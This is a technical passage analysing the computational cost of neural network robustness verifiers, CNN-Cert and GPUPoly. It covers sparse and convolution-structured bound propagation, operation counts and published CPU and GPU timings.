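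To multiply a sparse coefficient matrix by a sparse weight matrix, a program handles one row of the coefficient matrix at a time:

1. Read the next nonzero coefficient and its column number, j.
2. Find row j of the weight matrix, which describes what neuron j reads.
3. Multiply each nonzero weight in that row by the coefficient.
4. Add each result to the running total for its column.
5. After the last coefficient, write the nonzero totals and their column numbers to the new matrix.

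Step 4 involves a lot of merging. In a layer with five 3 × 3 filters, a coefficient row starts with 45 nonzero entries. Each entry is multiplied by a weight row that also has 45 nonzero entries, which gives 2,025 products. These fall into only 125 columns, the 5 × 5 patch in five channels, so each new coefficient is a sum of about 16 products on average.

Each multiply-add in a sparse matrix product needs an index lookup and a write to an unpredictable position in memory. A dense matrix product reads numbers in order and performs many multiplications with a single instruction, so each multiply-add is much faster. If a sparse multiply-add takes 20 times as long as a dense one, skipping zeros saves time only when fewer than 1 in 20 of the products remain. The actual ratio depends on the processor, the library and the size of the matrices.

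Because of this overhead, a sparse program can be slower than one that multiplies all the zeros. Boopathy and colleagues wrote a sparse version of Fast-Lin to compare with CNN-Cert. On their smallest network, the sparse version took about twice as long as ordinary Fast-Lin.

The general format makes no use of the regularity of a convolution. It stores a column number for each of the 129,600 nonzero entries, although a short formula could give the same positions. It also stores each weight hundreds of times. However, it works for any pattern of zeros, including those from pruning.

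### Keeping the bounds in convolution form

Programs that run convolutional networks seldom build the large sparse matrix. NVIDIA describes the main method on its GPUs as a matrix product that the hardware assembles as needed from patches of the image, without creating the matrices in memory. With a 3 × 3 filter and 128 channels, each output is the dot product of two lists of 1,152 numbers, and the calculation leaves out the zeros outside the patch.

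CNN-Cert applies a similar idea to the bounds. For each neuron, it stores the coefficients as a small patch. The neuron's position determines the patch's position, so CNN-Cert needs no column numbers. It also stores no coefficients outside the receptive field.

The method works on blocks, each made up of an activation layer and the convolution that follows it. Let z be the values that enter the activation and y the values that leave the convolution. At position p, filter f produces

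y(p, f) = Σ W(f, i, c) · ReLU(z(p + i, c)) + b(f).

The sum runs over every offset i within the filter and every input channel c, W holds the filter's weights, and b is the constant. Positions and offsets each have a horizontal and a vertical part. Boopathy and colleagues write the two enclosing lines of each activation as

α_L(z + β_L) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ α_U(z + β_U).

For an unstable ReLU with input between l and u, the upper line has α_U = u/(u − l) and β_U = −l. Each neuron has its own α and β because each has its own l and u.

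As in any backward pass, the sign of each weight decides which line the verifier uses. Let W⁺ be the filter with its negative weights set to zero, and W⁻ the filter with its positive weights set to zero. Then

y(p, f) ≤ Σ A(p, f, i, c) · z(p + i, c) + B(p, f),

where

A(p, f, i, c) = W⁺(f, i, c) · α_U(p + i, c) + W⁻(f, i, c) · α_L(p + i, c)

and

B(p, f) = Σ [W⁺(f, i, c) · α_U(p + i, c) · β_U(p + i, c) + W⁻(f, i, c) · α_L(p + i, c) · β_L(p + i, c)] + b(f).

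Swapping the upper and lower lines gives the lower bound.

The bound has the same form as a convolution, except that the coefficients A depend on the position p, while the weights W are the same at every position. The coefficients vary because the ReLUs under the filter have different slopes at different positions. The verifier can still skip the zeros of the convolution, but it can't reuse one set of coefficients at every position. In the second layer of the MNIST network, it has to store 129,600 coefficients for each side of the bounds instead of 225 weights.

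The next step goes back through the convolution that produced z. Let V be the weights of that convolution and d its input channels. Substituting its formula gives a new set of coefficients,

A′(p, f, h, d) = Σ A(p, f, i, c) · V(c, h − i, d),

with the sum over i and c. The offset h − i has to lie within the filter V, so only a few terms contribute to each new coefficient. This calculation is itself a convolution, of the patch of coefficients with the filter. A patch of width w and a filter of width k give a new patch of width w + k − 1, which is the growth of the receptive field described above. The verifier then applies the slopes of the next activation layer and repeats the step until it reaches the input.

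A one-dimensional example shows both steps. Four inputs have the values −1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and each can change by up to 0.25. A first filter with weights (1, 3) produces three hidden values, and after the ReLUs a second filter with weights (2, −1) produces two outputs:

- z₁ = x₁ + 3x₂, which lies between −1 and 1
- z₂ = x₂ + 3x₃, which lies between 1 and 3
- z₃ = x₃ + 3x₄, which lies between −0.5 and 1.5
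- y₁ = 2·ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)
- y₂ = 2·ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(z₃)

The first ReLU is unstable, and its upper line is (z₁ + 1)/2. The second is stable, so its output is z₂. The third is unstable, and under CROWN's usual rule its lower line is z₃. The upper bounds are therefore

y₁ ≤ z₁ − z₂ + 1 and y₂ ≤ 2z₂ − z₃.

The filter (2, −1) has become (1, −1) at the first position and remains (2, −1) at the second. Going back through the first filter gives

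y₁ ≤ x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₃ + 1 and y₂ ≤ 2x₂ + 5x₃ − 3x₄.

Each patch has grown from two coefficients to three, so each bound uses only three of the four inputs. Substituting the input ranges gives upper bounds of 0.5 for y₁ and 6 for y₂, compared with 1 and 6 from interval bound propagation.

Storing the coefficients this way doesn't loosen the bounds, since the arithmetic is the same apart from the omitted zeros. Boopathy and colleagues checked this on an eight-layer MNIST network. When CNN-Cert and CROWN used the same lines to bound each ReLU, their average certified radii differed by at most 0.0001.

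CNN-Cert's patches have a regular shape, so they also suit hardware that works best on dense blocks of numbers. GPUPoly uses this regularity on a GPU, as a later section describes.

### The published cost and a direct count

Boopathy and colleagues give CNN-Cert's running time as O(r²m⁶k⁴n³) for a network with m convolutional layers, each with n filters of width k and a stride of 1, and an input image of width r. For the equivalent fully connected network, they give O(r⁶m²n³). The second formula is the previous section's estimate with N = r²n neurons per layer, since m²·(r²n)³ = r⁶m²n³.

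Dividing the fully connected cost by CNN-Cert's cost gives

r⁶m²n³ / (r²m⁶k⁴n³) = (r/mk)⁴.

Doubling the number of filters multiplies both running times by eight, so the number of filters cancels in the ratio, as it did in the share of nonzero entries. The product mk is roughly the width of the receptive field after m layers, so by this formula the advantage of CNN-Cert disappears as the receptive field approaches the size of the image. The fourth power makes the decline steep. For 28-pixel images and 3 × 3 filters, the ratio is 94 with three layers and 3.2 with seven. These figures leave out constant factors, so they are a better guide to the trend than to the actual speed-up.

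The paper states CNN-Cert's cost without deriving it, and a direct count gives a lower power of m. Consider the product that takes the coefficients of one layer from i steps back to i + 1. The coefficient matrix has r²n rows, one for each neuron in the layer. The receptive field is i(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide, which is at most ik, so each row has at most (ik)²n nonzero entries. Each entry meets k²n nonzero weights. The product therefore takes about

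r²n × (ik)²n × k²n = r²k⁴n³ · i²

multiply-adds. To bound layer L, the verifier needs products for i = 1 to L − 1, and the sum of i² over that range is about L³/3. Adding up L³/3 over all m layers gives about m⁴/12. The total is O(r²m⁴k⁴n³), which agrees with the published formula in everything except the power of m.

The extra m² may come from a program that compares every entry of the old patch with every entry of the new one, instead of only the pairs that the filter connects. Each row would then involve about (ik)²n × (ik)²n pairs at step i. The sum of i⁴ up to L is about L⁵/5, and summing this over the layers gives about m⁶/30, so the cost would be O(r²m⁶k⁴n³), which matches the published bound. This is a guess, but it would also explain why the filter width has the same power in both counts.

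The difference matters most in deep networks. With m⁴ in place of m⁶, the speedup over the fully connected case becomes (r/k)⁴/m², which falls much more slowly with depth. It stays above 1 even when the receptive field covers the whole image. The coefficient matrix is then full, but the weight matrix is still sparse, so each product takes fewer operations by a factor of (r/k)². For 28 × 28 pixel images and 3 × 3 filters, that factor is 87.

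The next table gives exact counts for MNIST networks with five 3 × 3 filters per layer. The counts cover only one side of the intermediate bounds and exclude the final pass from the outputs. The last column counts every pair of old and new entries.

| Convolutional layers | Full matrices | Nonzero products only | Every pair of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.6 billion | 8.8 million | 31.7 million |
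| 7 | 179.5 billion | 189 million | 2.12 billion |

When the number of layers rises from three to seven, the saving falls from about 4,300-fold to 950-fold if the program multiplies only nonzero entries, and from about 1,200-fold to 85-fold if it goes through every pair. Both declines are smaller than the formulas predict, partly because the formulas take the receptive field after i steps to be ik pixels wide, which overstates it more as i grows. After six steps with 3 × 3 filters, ik is 18 pixels, but the true width is 13.

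Even the smallest of these counts, 189 million multiply-adds for one side of the bounds, is about 350 times the roughly 0.53 million needed for a forward pass through the seven convolutional layers. Boopathy and colleagues describe CNN-Cert's running time as similar to that of forward propagation, in contrast to exact verifiers such as Reluplex. CNN-Cert and forward propagation are similar only in the loose sense that both take time polynomial in the size of the network.

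## Testing the estimate against the CNN-Cert timings

The last two sections estimated the amount of computation by counting multiply-adds. Boopathy and colleagues' 2018 experiments with CNN-Cert seem to be the fullest published test of how well those counts predict running time. The researchers varied the depth of a convolutional network and its number of filters, and timed CNN-Cert against one program that multiplies all the zeros and another that skips them.

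The results are now historical, since every program ran on a CPU and the released code has been a read-only archive since July 2024. Later methods, such as the solvers in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, also use the structure of convolutions but run on a GPU. The timings are still useful because, combined with the counts, they show how many operations each program performed and how fast.

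### How the experiments worked

The main tests used 19 networks built from 3 × 3 convolutions and a fully connected output layer. Each classified MNIST or CIFAR-10 images and had 5, 10 or 20 filters per convolutional layer. Boopathy and colleagues include the output layer when they count layers, so their eight-layer network has seven convolutions.

For each network, Boopathy and colleagues timed the search for the certified radius on ten random test images and averaged the times. The programs were written in Python, with NumPy for matrix arithmetic and numba for compiling loops into machine code, and ran on a Zen-generation AMD server processor. According to their notes on the code, CNN-Cert's search takes 15 steps and Fast-Lin's may take fewer. The calculations below assume 15 for both.

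Fast-Lin accepts only fully connected layers, so Boopathy and colleagues converted each convolution into its equivalent matrix. They timed the ordinary version of Fast-Lin, which multiplies full matrices, and a sparse version they made. They published CNN-Cert's speed-up over the sparse version but not the sparse version's running time. Multiplying the speed-up by CNN-Cert's time gives that running time, to within the rounding of the two figures.

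CNN-Cert and Fast-Lin also computed slightly different bounds. In these tests CNN-Cert, like CROWN, used separate coefficient matrices for the upper and lower bounds, while Fast-Lin used one for both (Zhang, 2018, *bound_fastlin_fastlip.py*). CNN-Cert did twice as many matrix products as Fast-Lin for a given network, and its certified radii were 11% to 36% larger.

### Times by depth

The table gives the average time per image, in seconds, for the MNIST networks with five filters per layer. It uses the ℓ2 results because some of the ℓ∞ runs were unusually slow. A later section discusses why.

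| Layers | CNN-Cert | Fast-Lin, full matrices | Fast-Lin, sparse (derived) | Speed-up over full | Speed-up over sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 1.3 | 11.7 | 20.9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3.99 | 2.3 | 15.8 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 9.19 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 18.47 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 4.68 | 26.18 | 10.8 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 8.24 | 33.36 | 13.2 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 14.14 | 47.44 | 17.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

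CNN-Cert was the fastest program at every depth, but its advantage shrank steadily after three layers. Its speed-up over the sparse version of Fast-Lin fell from 20.9 at two layers (about 25 for the other two norms) to 1.2 at eight. On the CIFAR-10 networks with five filters, the speed-up over the sparse version also fell, from 2.8 at five layers to 1.0 at eight.

A speed-up of 1.2 is hard to distinguish from no speed-up, because repeated measurements of the same network differed by more than a factor of 1.2. Boopathy and colleagues report 14.1 seconds for CNN-Cert on the eight-layer network in one table and 18.2 seconds in another. For the four-layer network, their figures range from 0.85 to 1.31 seconds. Fast-Lin took 46 and 47 seconds on the eight-layer network for two of the norms and 112 seconds for the third, although the matrices were the same size.

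One appendix row also seems to be mislabelled. It gives 5.7 seconds for a five-layer MNIST network, more than twice the time in the table above. Its certified radii almost exactly match those of the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, so the time probably belongs to that network.

### Sparse against full matrices

The two versions of Fast-Lin show how much time a general sparse format saves without any special treatment of convolutions. On the two-layer network, the sparse version took 1.8 times as long as the ordinary one. It was 1.7 times faster with three layers and 2.1 to 2.8 times faster with four to eight layers. On the four-layer network with 20 filters, it was 5 times faster, taking about 36 seconds instead of 180.

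Multiplying zeros explains little of the two-layer result. With only one convolution, the hidden neurons take the image directly as input, so their bounds need no matrix products. Only the final pass from the ten outputs needs them, and it takes at most 26.5 million multiply-adds per search step even with full matrices. Fast-Lin multiplied the larger matrices at about 60 billion multiply-adds per second. At that rate, 15 such steps would take less than a hundredth of a second. Fast-Lin took 0.71 seconds, so it spent nearly all of that time on something other than matrix products. The speed-ups of 20.9 and 25 over the sparse version, the largest in all the experiments, also have little to do with matrix products.

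The sparse version's lead over full matrices did not shrink as networks deepened to eight layers, despite fill-in. The weight matrices stay sparse at any depth, and the rates at the end of this section show that the sparse program also became more efficient as its matrices grew.

### Filters and the crossover

The next table shows the effect of adding filters, again with ℓ2 times in seconds.

| Network | Filters per layer | CNN-Cert | Fast-Lin, sparse (derived) | Speed-up |
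|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 5 | 0.88 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| | 10 | 3.20 | 11 | 3.5 |
| | 20 | 17.19 | 36 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 5 | 14.14 | 17 | 1.2 |
| | 10 | 61.72 | 62 | 1.0 |
| | 20 | 422.78 | 254 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 5 | 4.18 | 12 | 2.8 |
| | 10 | 16.93 | 34 | 2.0 |
| | 20 | 98.25 | 108 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 5 | 16.11 | 23 | 1.4 |
| | 10 | 67.13 | 67 | 1.0 |
| | 20 | 430.64 | 301 | 0.7 |

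A speed-up below 1 means that CNN-Cert was slower. On the eight-layer MNIST network with 20 filters, CNN-Cert took about seven minutes per image, and the sparse version of Fast-Lin took a little over four. On the two deeper networks, CNN-Cert became the slower method at about ten filters. On the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, it was still slightly faster at 20 filters.

Boopathy and colleagues write in the main text that CNN-Cert is faster than the sparse version and that its advantage shrinks with network size. The first claim holds for the five networks in the main table, where the smallest speed-up over the sparse version is 1.4. It doesn't hold for all the networks in the appendix, which include the deeper ones with 10 and 20 filters, so the main table alone doesn't show that the advantage disappears for some networks.

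Depth affected the crossover more than the number of neurons did. The eight-layer MNIST network and the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, each with 20 filters, have nearly the same number of hidden neurons (58,240 and 58,720). CNN-Cert took 423 seconds on the MNIST network and 98 on the CIFAR-10 network, and its speed-ups over the sparse version were 0.6 and 1.1 respectively.

Boopathy and colleagues give no full-matrix time for the eight-layer network with 20 filters. By direct count, it needs about 10 trillion multiply-adds per search step. Fast-Lin took 180 seconds on the four-layer network with 20 filters, which needs 1.73 trillion per step. At the same rate, the eight-layer network would take about 1,050 seconds. CNN-Cert would then be about 2.5 times faster than full matrices on this network, although it was slower than sparse ones.

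### How fast the times grow with depth

If running time grows as a power of depth, a plot of log time against log depth is a straight line whose slope is that power. Fitting such a line to CNN-Cert's seven MNIST times with five filters gives a power of 4.0 if the depth includes the output layer and 2.9 if it includes only the convolutions. The second power is smaller because the same rise in time corresponds to a larger relative increase in depth. Going from four layers to eight doubles the depth, but counting only the convolutions, the same change is from three to seven, a factor of 2.33.

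The published cost formula grows with the sixth power of the number of convolutions, and the direct count in the previous section grows with the fourth. Both assume that every layer is as wide as the input image, but in these networks the layers shrink, from 3,380 neurons in the first to 980 in the seventh. The exact counts from the previous section take this into account.

| Prediction for CNN-Cert | Increase from 3 to 7 convolutions |
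|---|---|
| Published formula, sixth power | 161 times |
| Direct count, fourth power | 30 times |
| Exact count of every pair of old and new entries | 67 times |
| Exact count of nonzero products | 22 times |
| Measured time | 16 times |

The exact count of nonzero products fits the CNN-Cert timings best. This is evidence against the previous section's guess that CNN-Cert compares every old entry with every new one, but it doesn't rule that out. A program that compares every pair might process each pair faster when the patches are larger, so its running time would grow more slowly than the number of pairs.

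The estimate for full matrices is closer to the measured times. From three to seven convolutions, the number of matrix products rises from 3 to 21, a factor of 7. The exact count, which takes into account that the layers shrink, rises by a factor of 4.8, and Fast-Lin's measured time rose by a factor of 5.2. The count was similarly close for the two largest networks that Weng and colleagues tested, whose hidden layers all have the same width.

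Boopathy and colleagues also tested networks with residual connections, where each block contains two convolutions. CNN-Cert took 2.3 seconds with two blocks, 10 with three, 28 with four and 66 with five. The running time grew as the number of blocks raised to a power of about 3.7, similar to the result for plain convolutional networks.

### How fast the times grow with the number of filters

Both cost formulas grow with the cube of the number of filters, so going from 5 filters to 20 should multiply the time by 64. For the MNIST networks, exact counts of nonzero products increase by a factor of only 43 with four layers and 57 with eight. The increases are smaller because the first convolution always reads a single-channel image, so the products that involve it grow only with the square of the number of filters.

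CNN-Cert's measured times grew even more slowly, by a factor of 20 on the four-layer network and 30 on the eight-layer one. These factors correspond to powers of 2.1 and 2.5, and the powers for the two CIFAR-10 networks in the table fall between them.

The power also increased with the number of filters. On the eight-layer MNIST network, the first doubling of the filters multiplied the time by 4.4 and the second by 6.9. Extrapolating from the first doubling would have predicted 269 seconds for 20 filters, but the measured time was 423 seconds. The growth seems to approach cubic as networks get larger, so a power fitted to small networks will underestimate the time for a large one.

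The formulas also predict that the number of filters has no effect on CNN-Cert's speed-up over full matrices, and the measured timings support this. The speed-up was 10.5 with either 5 or 20 filters on the four-layer MNIST network, and 10.1 with either 5 or 10 filters on the five-layer CIFAR-10 network.

### Why skipping thousands of operations saves so little time

On the four-layer MNIST network with five filters, Fast-Lin with full matrices needs 37.6 billion multiply-adds per search step for the intermediate bounds. CNN-Cert needs 17.6 million, split equally between its two coefficient matrices. This is about 2,100 times fewer, but CNN-Cert was only 10.5 times faster. On the eight-layer network, CNN-Cert needs about 475 times fewer multiply-adds and was 3.4 times faster. Boopathy and colleagues published full-matrix times for 13 of the 19 networks, and CNN-Cert was between about 3 and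 17 times faster on those.

The published formulas predict speed-ups of 94 times for the four-layer network and 3.2 times for the eight-layer one. The second figure is close to the measured 3.4, but probably by coincidence. The formulas leave out constant factors and differences in operating speed, and the resulting errors happen to cancel for the eight-layer network.

Dividing the number of multiply-adds by the time gives a rough rate for each program, shown below in billions per second. The counts cover 15 search steps and leave out the final pass from the outputs. For full matrices, they include the multiplications by zero.

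| MNIST network | CNN-Cert | Fast-Lin, sparse | Fast-Lin, full matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 5 filters | 0.30 | 0.03 | 61 |
| 8 layers, 5 filters | 0.40 | 0.17 | 57 |
| 4 layers, 20 filters | 0.66 | 0.16 | 144 |
| 8 layers, 20 filters | 0.76 | 0.63 | not timed |

The full-matrix program performed 140 to 220 times as many multiply-adds per second as CNN-Cert. In Zhang's code, each step back through a layer is a single call to NumPy's matrix multiplication, which uses a library tuned for the processor. The library divides the matrices into blocks that fit in the processor's fast memory, so it can reuse each number many times after loading it. CNN-Cert's patches are small, and it must also match coefficients with weights, so the processor spends more time on each multiplication.

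Several processor cores probably shared the full-matrix work. Weng and colleagues ran their tests on one core of an Intel processor, which performed about 24 to 26 billion multiply-adds per second on their largest networks if each search took the maximum of 15 steps. Boopathy and colleagues name their processor but don't say how many cores each program could use.

The choice of maths library also affects CNN-Cert's speed-up, because a faster or slower library would change Fast-Lin's full-matrix times without any change to CNN-Cert itself. The installation notes for CROWN, which appear in Ecosyste.ms' *CROWN-Robustness-Certification*, include a step for users with AMD processors to install a version of NumPy without Intel's maths library. The instructions for CNN-Cert have no such step.

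The rates also help explain the crossover with sparse Fast-Lin. Between the smallest and largest networks in the table, sparse Fast-Lin's rate rose about 20 times, while CNN-Cert's rose 2.5 times. Sparse Fast-Lin probably has a large overhead for handling each matrix, which matters less when the matrix has more nonzero entries. Even on the largest network, CNN-Cert was slightly faster per multiply-add, but it took longer overall because it computed two coefficient matrices instead of one. The second matrix also gave CNN-Cert a tighter result on that network, with an average ℓ2 radius of 0.0494 compared with Fast-Lin's 0.0365.

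A version of CNN-Cert that uses Fast-Lin's parallel lines could skip the second matrix, because it is identical to the first. On the eight-layer network with five filters, Boopathy and colleagues measured 18.25 seconds for such a version and 18.22 seconds for the usual one, so the program seems to compute both matrices anyway. Removing the duplicate work might have roughly halved this version's time and moved the crossover to larger networks.

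CROWN is a closer match for CNN-Cert than Fast-Lin is, because it also computes two matrices and certifies the same radii when it uses the same lines. On that eight-layer network, CROWN with full matrices took 208 seconds for the ℓ2 norm, so CNN-Cert's speed-up is 11.4 over CROWN, compared with 3.4 over Fast-Lin. Twice as many matrix products would account for only about 95 of those 208 seconds, so part of the larger speed-up comes from some other inefficiency in the CROWN program.

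## Exploiting convolution structure on a GPU

In the previous section's CPU tests, CNN-Cert did much less arithmetic but ran only modestly faster, because the processor could do arithmetic at a much higher rate when multiplying full matrices. A GPU's speed depends even more on regular arithmetic, so skipping zeros saves time on a GPU only if the remaining work stays regular. GPUPoly keeps it regular by packing each neuron's nonzero coefficients into a small dense block.

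### Why sparse lists and full matrices both cause trouble

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, in groups that carry out the same instruction. It reads memory fastest when the threads in a group read adjacent numbers, because one fetch then serves the whole group. The scattered lookups of a general sparse format require many separate fetches. If rows differ in length, the threads with short rows also wait until the longest row is finished.

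DeepPoly's CPU program stores each neuron's formula as a list of earlier neurons and their coefficients. This works tolerably on a CPU, where each core goes through its own lists independently, but a CPU can process far fewer lists at once than a GPU. Müller and colleagues note that the lists make no use of the regular shape of a convolution and don't suit hardware that applies one instruction to many numbers.

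Full matrices are regular but too large. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list the image classifier VGG-16, which has about 150,000 inputs, among the benchmarks. Its first layer applies 64 filters to a 224 × 224 image, which gives 3.2 million neurons. That layer's full matrix would take about 1.9 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Its nonzero entries, at most 27 per neuron, take about 350 megabytes. The GPUs available to competitors had 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory.

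Backward bound propagation needs far more memory than training the same network on a GPU, because it starts from every neuron in every hidden layer, whereas the backward pass in training starts from a single number, the training loss.

### Going backwards without the matrix

A transposed convolution gives the same result as multiplying by the transpose of the convolution's matrix, without building the matrix. It follows the connections of an ordinary convolution in reverse, multiplying the number at each output position by the filter's weights and adding the results to the patch of inputs that the output reads.

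*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) extracts single rows from matrices that are too large to store. To get the row for one neuron, it applies the transposed convolution to an input with a 1 at that neuron and 0 everywhere else. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a program that builds the full matrix for 32 × 32 images. This works well at that size, but the paper recommends convolution operations for larger inputs.

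A backward step in a verifier is the same calculation with a neuron's current coefficients in place of the single 1. GPUPoly runs it only inside each neuron's receptive field, which avoids processing the many zeros in the rest of the image.

### GPUPoly's blocks

To do this, GPUPoly needs the size and position of each receptive field. The width follows the rule given earlier for receptive fields. Going back through filters of width f and stride s widens a block from W pixels to

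W′ = (W − 1)s + f, starting from W = 1.

The block includes every channel, so with C channels it has W′ × W′ × C coefficients. Its position follows from the accumulated stride S, the product of all the strides passed so far. If columns are counted from zero and there is no padding, the block for a neuron in column p starts at column S·p. The same rule gives the row, so GPUPoly, like CNN-Cert, stores no column numbers.

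Müller and colleagues illustrate this with two convolutions. The layer being bounded has 3 × 3 positions and two channels. It reads a 5 × 5 layer through 3 × 3 filters, and that layer reads a 6 × 6 layer through 2 × 2 filters. Both of these layers also have two channels, and both strides are 1. The widths are

W₁ = (1 − 1) × 1 + 3 = 3 and W₂ = (3 − 1) × 1 + 2 = 4.

| Steps back | Layer | Block for one neuron | Coefficients in the block | Entries in a full row |
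|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 5 × 2 | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 | 50 |
| 2 | 6 × 6 × 2 | 4 × 4 × 2 | 32 | 72 |

For the neuron in the first column and third row, the first block covers columns 1 to 3 and rows 3 to 5 of the 5 × 5 layer, and the second block covers columns 1 to 4 and rows 3 to 6 of the 6 × 6 layer.

To get from the first block to the second, GPUPoly multiplies each old coefficient by the filter's weights and adds the products to the new block:

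new(w·s + i, h·s + j, c) += old(w, h, d) × F(i, j, d, c).

Here w and h are the position in the old block, i and j the position in the filter, d the old channel and c the new one. For one pair of channels, each of the nine old positions contributes to a 2 × 2 patch of the new block, which makes 36 products. Each corner of the new block receives one product, each other position along an edge receives two, and each of the four middle positions receives four. There are four pairs of channels, so each neuron takes 144 products and the layer's 18 neurons take 2,592. Multiplying the full matrices would take 18 × 50 × 72 = 64,800 products, 25 times as many.

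The published pseudocode sets each new coefficient to zero inside the loop over filter positions. Taken literally, this would erase earlier contributions wherever they overlap. A reimplementation can avoid this by clearing the whole block once at the start.

The calculation amounts to a small transposed convolution for each neuron. GPUPoly processes neurons and new channels in parallel and runs the other loops in sequence. The channels are adjacent in memory, so neighbouring threads read and write neighbouring numbers. All blocks at a given step are the same size, so the threads also finish together.

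Fully connected layers have no zeros to skip, and GPUPoly treats them as ordinary dense matrix products. In a residual network, it works backward through the two branches separately, then aligns the two resulting blocks by position and adds them.

### Dropping stable neurons and working in chunks

DeepPoly completes a backward pass for every neuron that feeds a ReLU. Many of those passes are unnecessary, because the relaxation of a stable ReLU is already exact and tighter bounds on its input wouldn't improve it. GPUPoly stops early for these neurons:

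1. It runs interval bound propagation through the whole network to get a first set of bounds.
2. At each ReLU layer, it copies the rows of the neurons that might still be unstable into a smaller matrix.
3. It pushes those rows back through the network. At regular points on the way, it substitutes the bounds it already has for the layer it has reached, and removes any row whose neuron turns out to be stable.
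4. It assigns the new bounds to their neurons, updates the intervals of the later layers, and moves on to the next ReLU layer.

Removing rows is awkward when thousands of threads work at the same time, because the place each kept row is copied to depends on how many earlier rows are kept. GPUPoly marks each row with 1 (keep) or 0 (drop) and computes running totals in parallel to count the kept rows before each one. For the marks 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the counts are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3. The three kept rows therefore go to places 0, 1 and 2, and no two threads write to the same place.

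Early stopping doesn't change the final answer. If no neuron can be dropped, the extra steps cost little compared with the backward passes.

GPUPoly can also fill the smaller matrix with one chunk of neurons at a time, which helps when the coefficients don't fit in memory. For example, in a layer with 32 channels of 32 × 32 values, each neuron has a block of 15 × 15 × 32 = 7,200 coefficients after seven steps back through 3 × 3 filters. At eight bytes per coefficient, the blocks for the whole layer take 1.9 gigabytes for one side of the bounds, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for the full matrix. In a deeper network, the block grows until it covers the whole image and no longer saves memory, but a chunk of 1,000 neurons would still need only about 260 megabytes.

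### The cost of guarding against rounding errors

Each coefficient takes eight bytes because GPUPoly stores it as an interval, using two four-byte numbers. Computers round most results, so the outcome can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the addition comes first and 1 if the subtraction does. A bound slightly above zero could therefore be due to rounding, which would make the proof invalid.

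GPUPoly rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. It also widens its sums to allow for the different orders in which the network itself might add the terms. Müller and colleagues report that these precautions double the memory needed and more than double the number of floating-point operations. The precautions also prevent GPUPoly from using standard matrix libraries, so it has its own multiplication routine.

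Not every verifier guards against rounding errors. DeepPoly does, but the CROWN-IBP program that Müller and colleagues used for comparison doesn't. In the 2026 competition report, PyRAT's developers mention floating-point soundness only for its CPU mode. A comparison of running times should note which programs have this protection, since it alone can at least double the running time.

### Measured times

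Müller and colleagues ran GPUPoly on an NVIDIA V100 GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, and DeepPoly on a 14-core Intel Xeon CPU at 2.6 GHz with 512 gigabytes. Each verifier made a single decision per image at a fixed ε. The two verified the same number of images on each of the six networks compared, for example 138 of 232 on the largest. The table gives median times. DiffAI is a training method that makes a network easier to prove robust.

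| Network | Neurons | Training | DeepPoly | GPUPoly | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,010 | Standard | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 920 |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,000 | Standard | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,020 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 3,010 | Standard | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,870 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 48,000 | DiffAI | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,000 | DiffAI | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
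| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 230,000 | DiffAI | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

Müller and colleagues report speed-ups of 190 to 68,000 times. The upper figure matches the table, but the smallest ratio of medians there is about 920. Their appendix plots times of roughly 40 to 120 milliseconds for the fully connected MNIST network, well above the table's median of 9 milliseconds. A time of 44 milliseconds would give a speed-up of 190, so the text and the plots may report results from an earlier version of the program. GPUPoly's medians in the table are also identical to those for its runs on all 10,000 test images, whereas DeepPoly ran on only the first 500.

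CROWN-IBP was faster than GPUPoly on all ten fully connected and ordinary convolutional networks, with median times below a millisecond. But on the three networks with standard training, it verified none of the 25,352 correctly classified images, while GPUPoly verified 20,695. CROWN-IBP processes images in batches, so its times may be averages over a batch.

On residual networks trained with DiffAI, GPUPoly appears to be over a thousand times faster than CROWN-IBP, but the comparison is unfair to CROWN-IBP. Its published program didn't support residual networks, so Müller and colleagues wrote their own version, which lacked batching and many of the original's other optimisations.

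### Where the speed-up comes from

GPUPoly differs from DeepPoly in its hardware, its data layout and its use of early stopping. Müller and colleagues didn't time these changes separately, so we can only roughly estimate how much each contributes to the difference in running time.

The fully connected MNIST network has no convolutions, so the block layout doesn't affect its running time. It has the same shape as the worked example in the section on depth and width, which needs about 4.5 billion multiply-adds to compute the upper and lower intermediate bounds. DeepPoly took 8.3 seconds, or about 0.5 billion multiply-adds per second. Weng and colleagues' program reached an estimated 24 to 26 billion per second on a single core. At that rate, the same work would take about 0.18 seconds, or perhaps 0.36 if guarding against rounding doubled the number of operations.

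By this estimate, DeepPoly's slow CPU code accounts for a factor of roughly 20 to 50 of the 920-fold speed-up. The GPU and early stopping together account for the remaining factor of 20 to 40. The estimate is crude because it combines timings from different machines, but it suggests that much of the speed-up did not require a GPU.

The block layout doesn't seem to add much speed of its own. ConvSuper is a convolutional network with standard training, and its 1,020-fold speed-up lies between those of the two fully connected networks. DeepPoly's lists already skip the zeros, so GPUPoly's blocks don't remove much more arithmetic. The blocks mainly help by letting a GPU do this arithmetic efficiently and within its memory.

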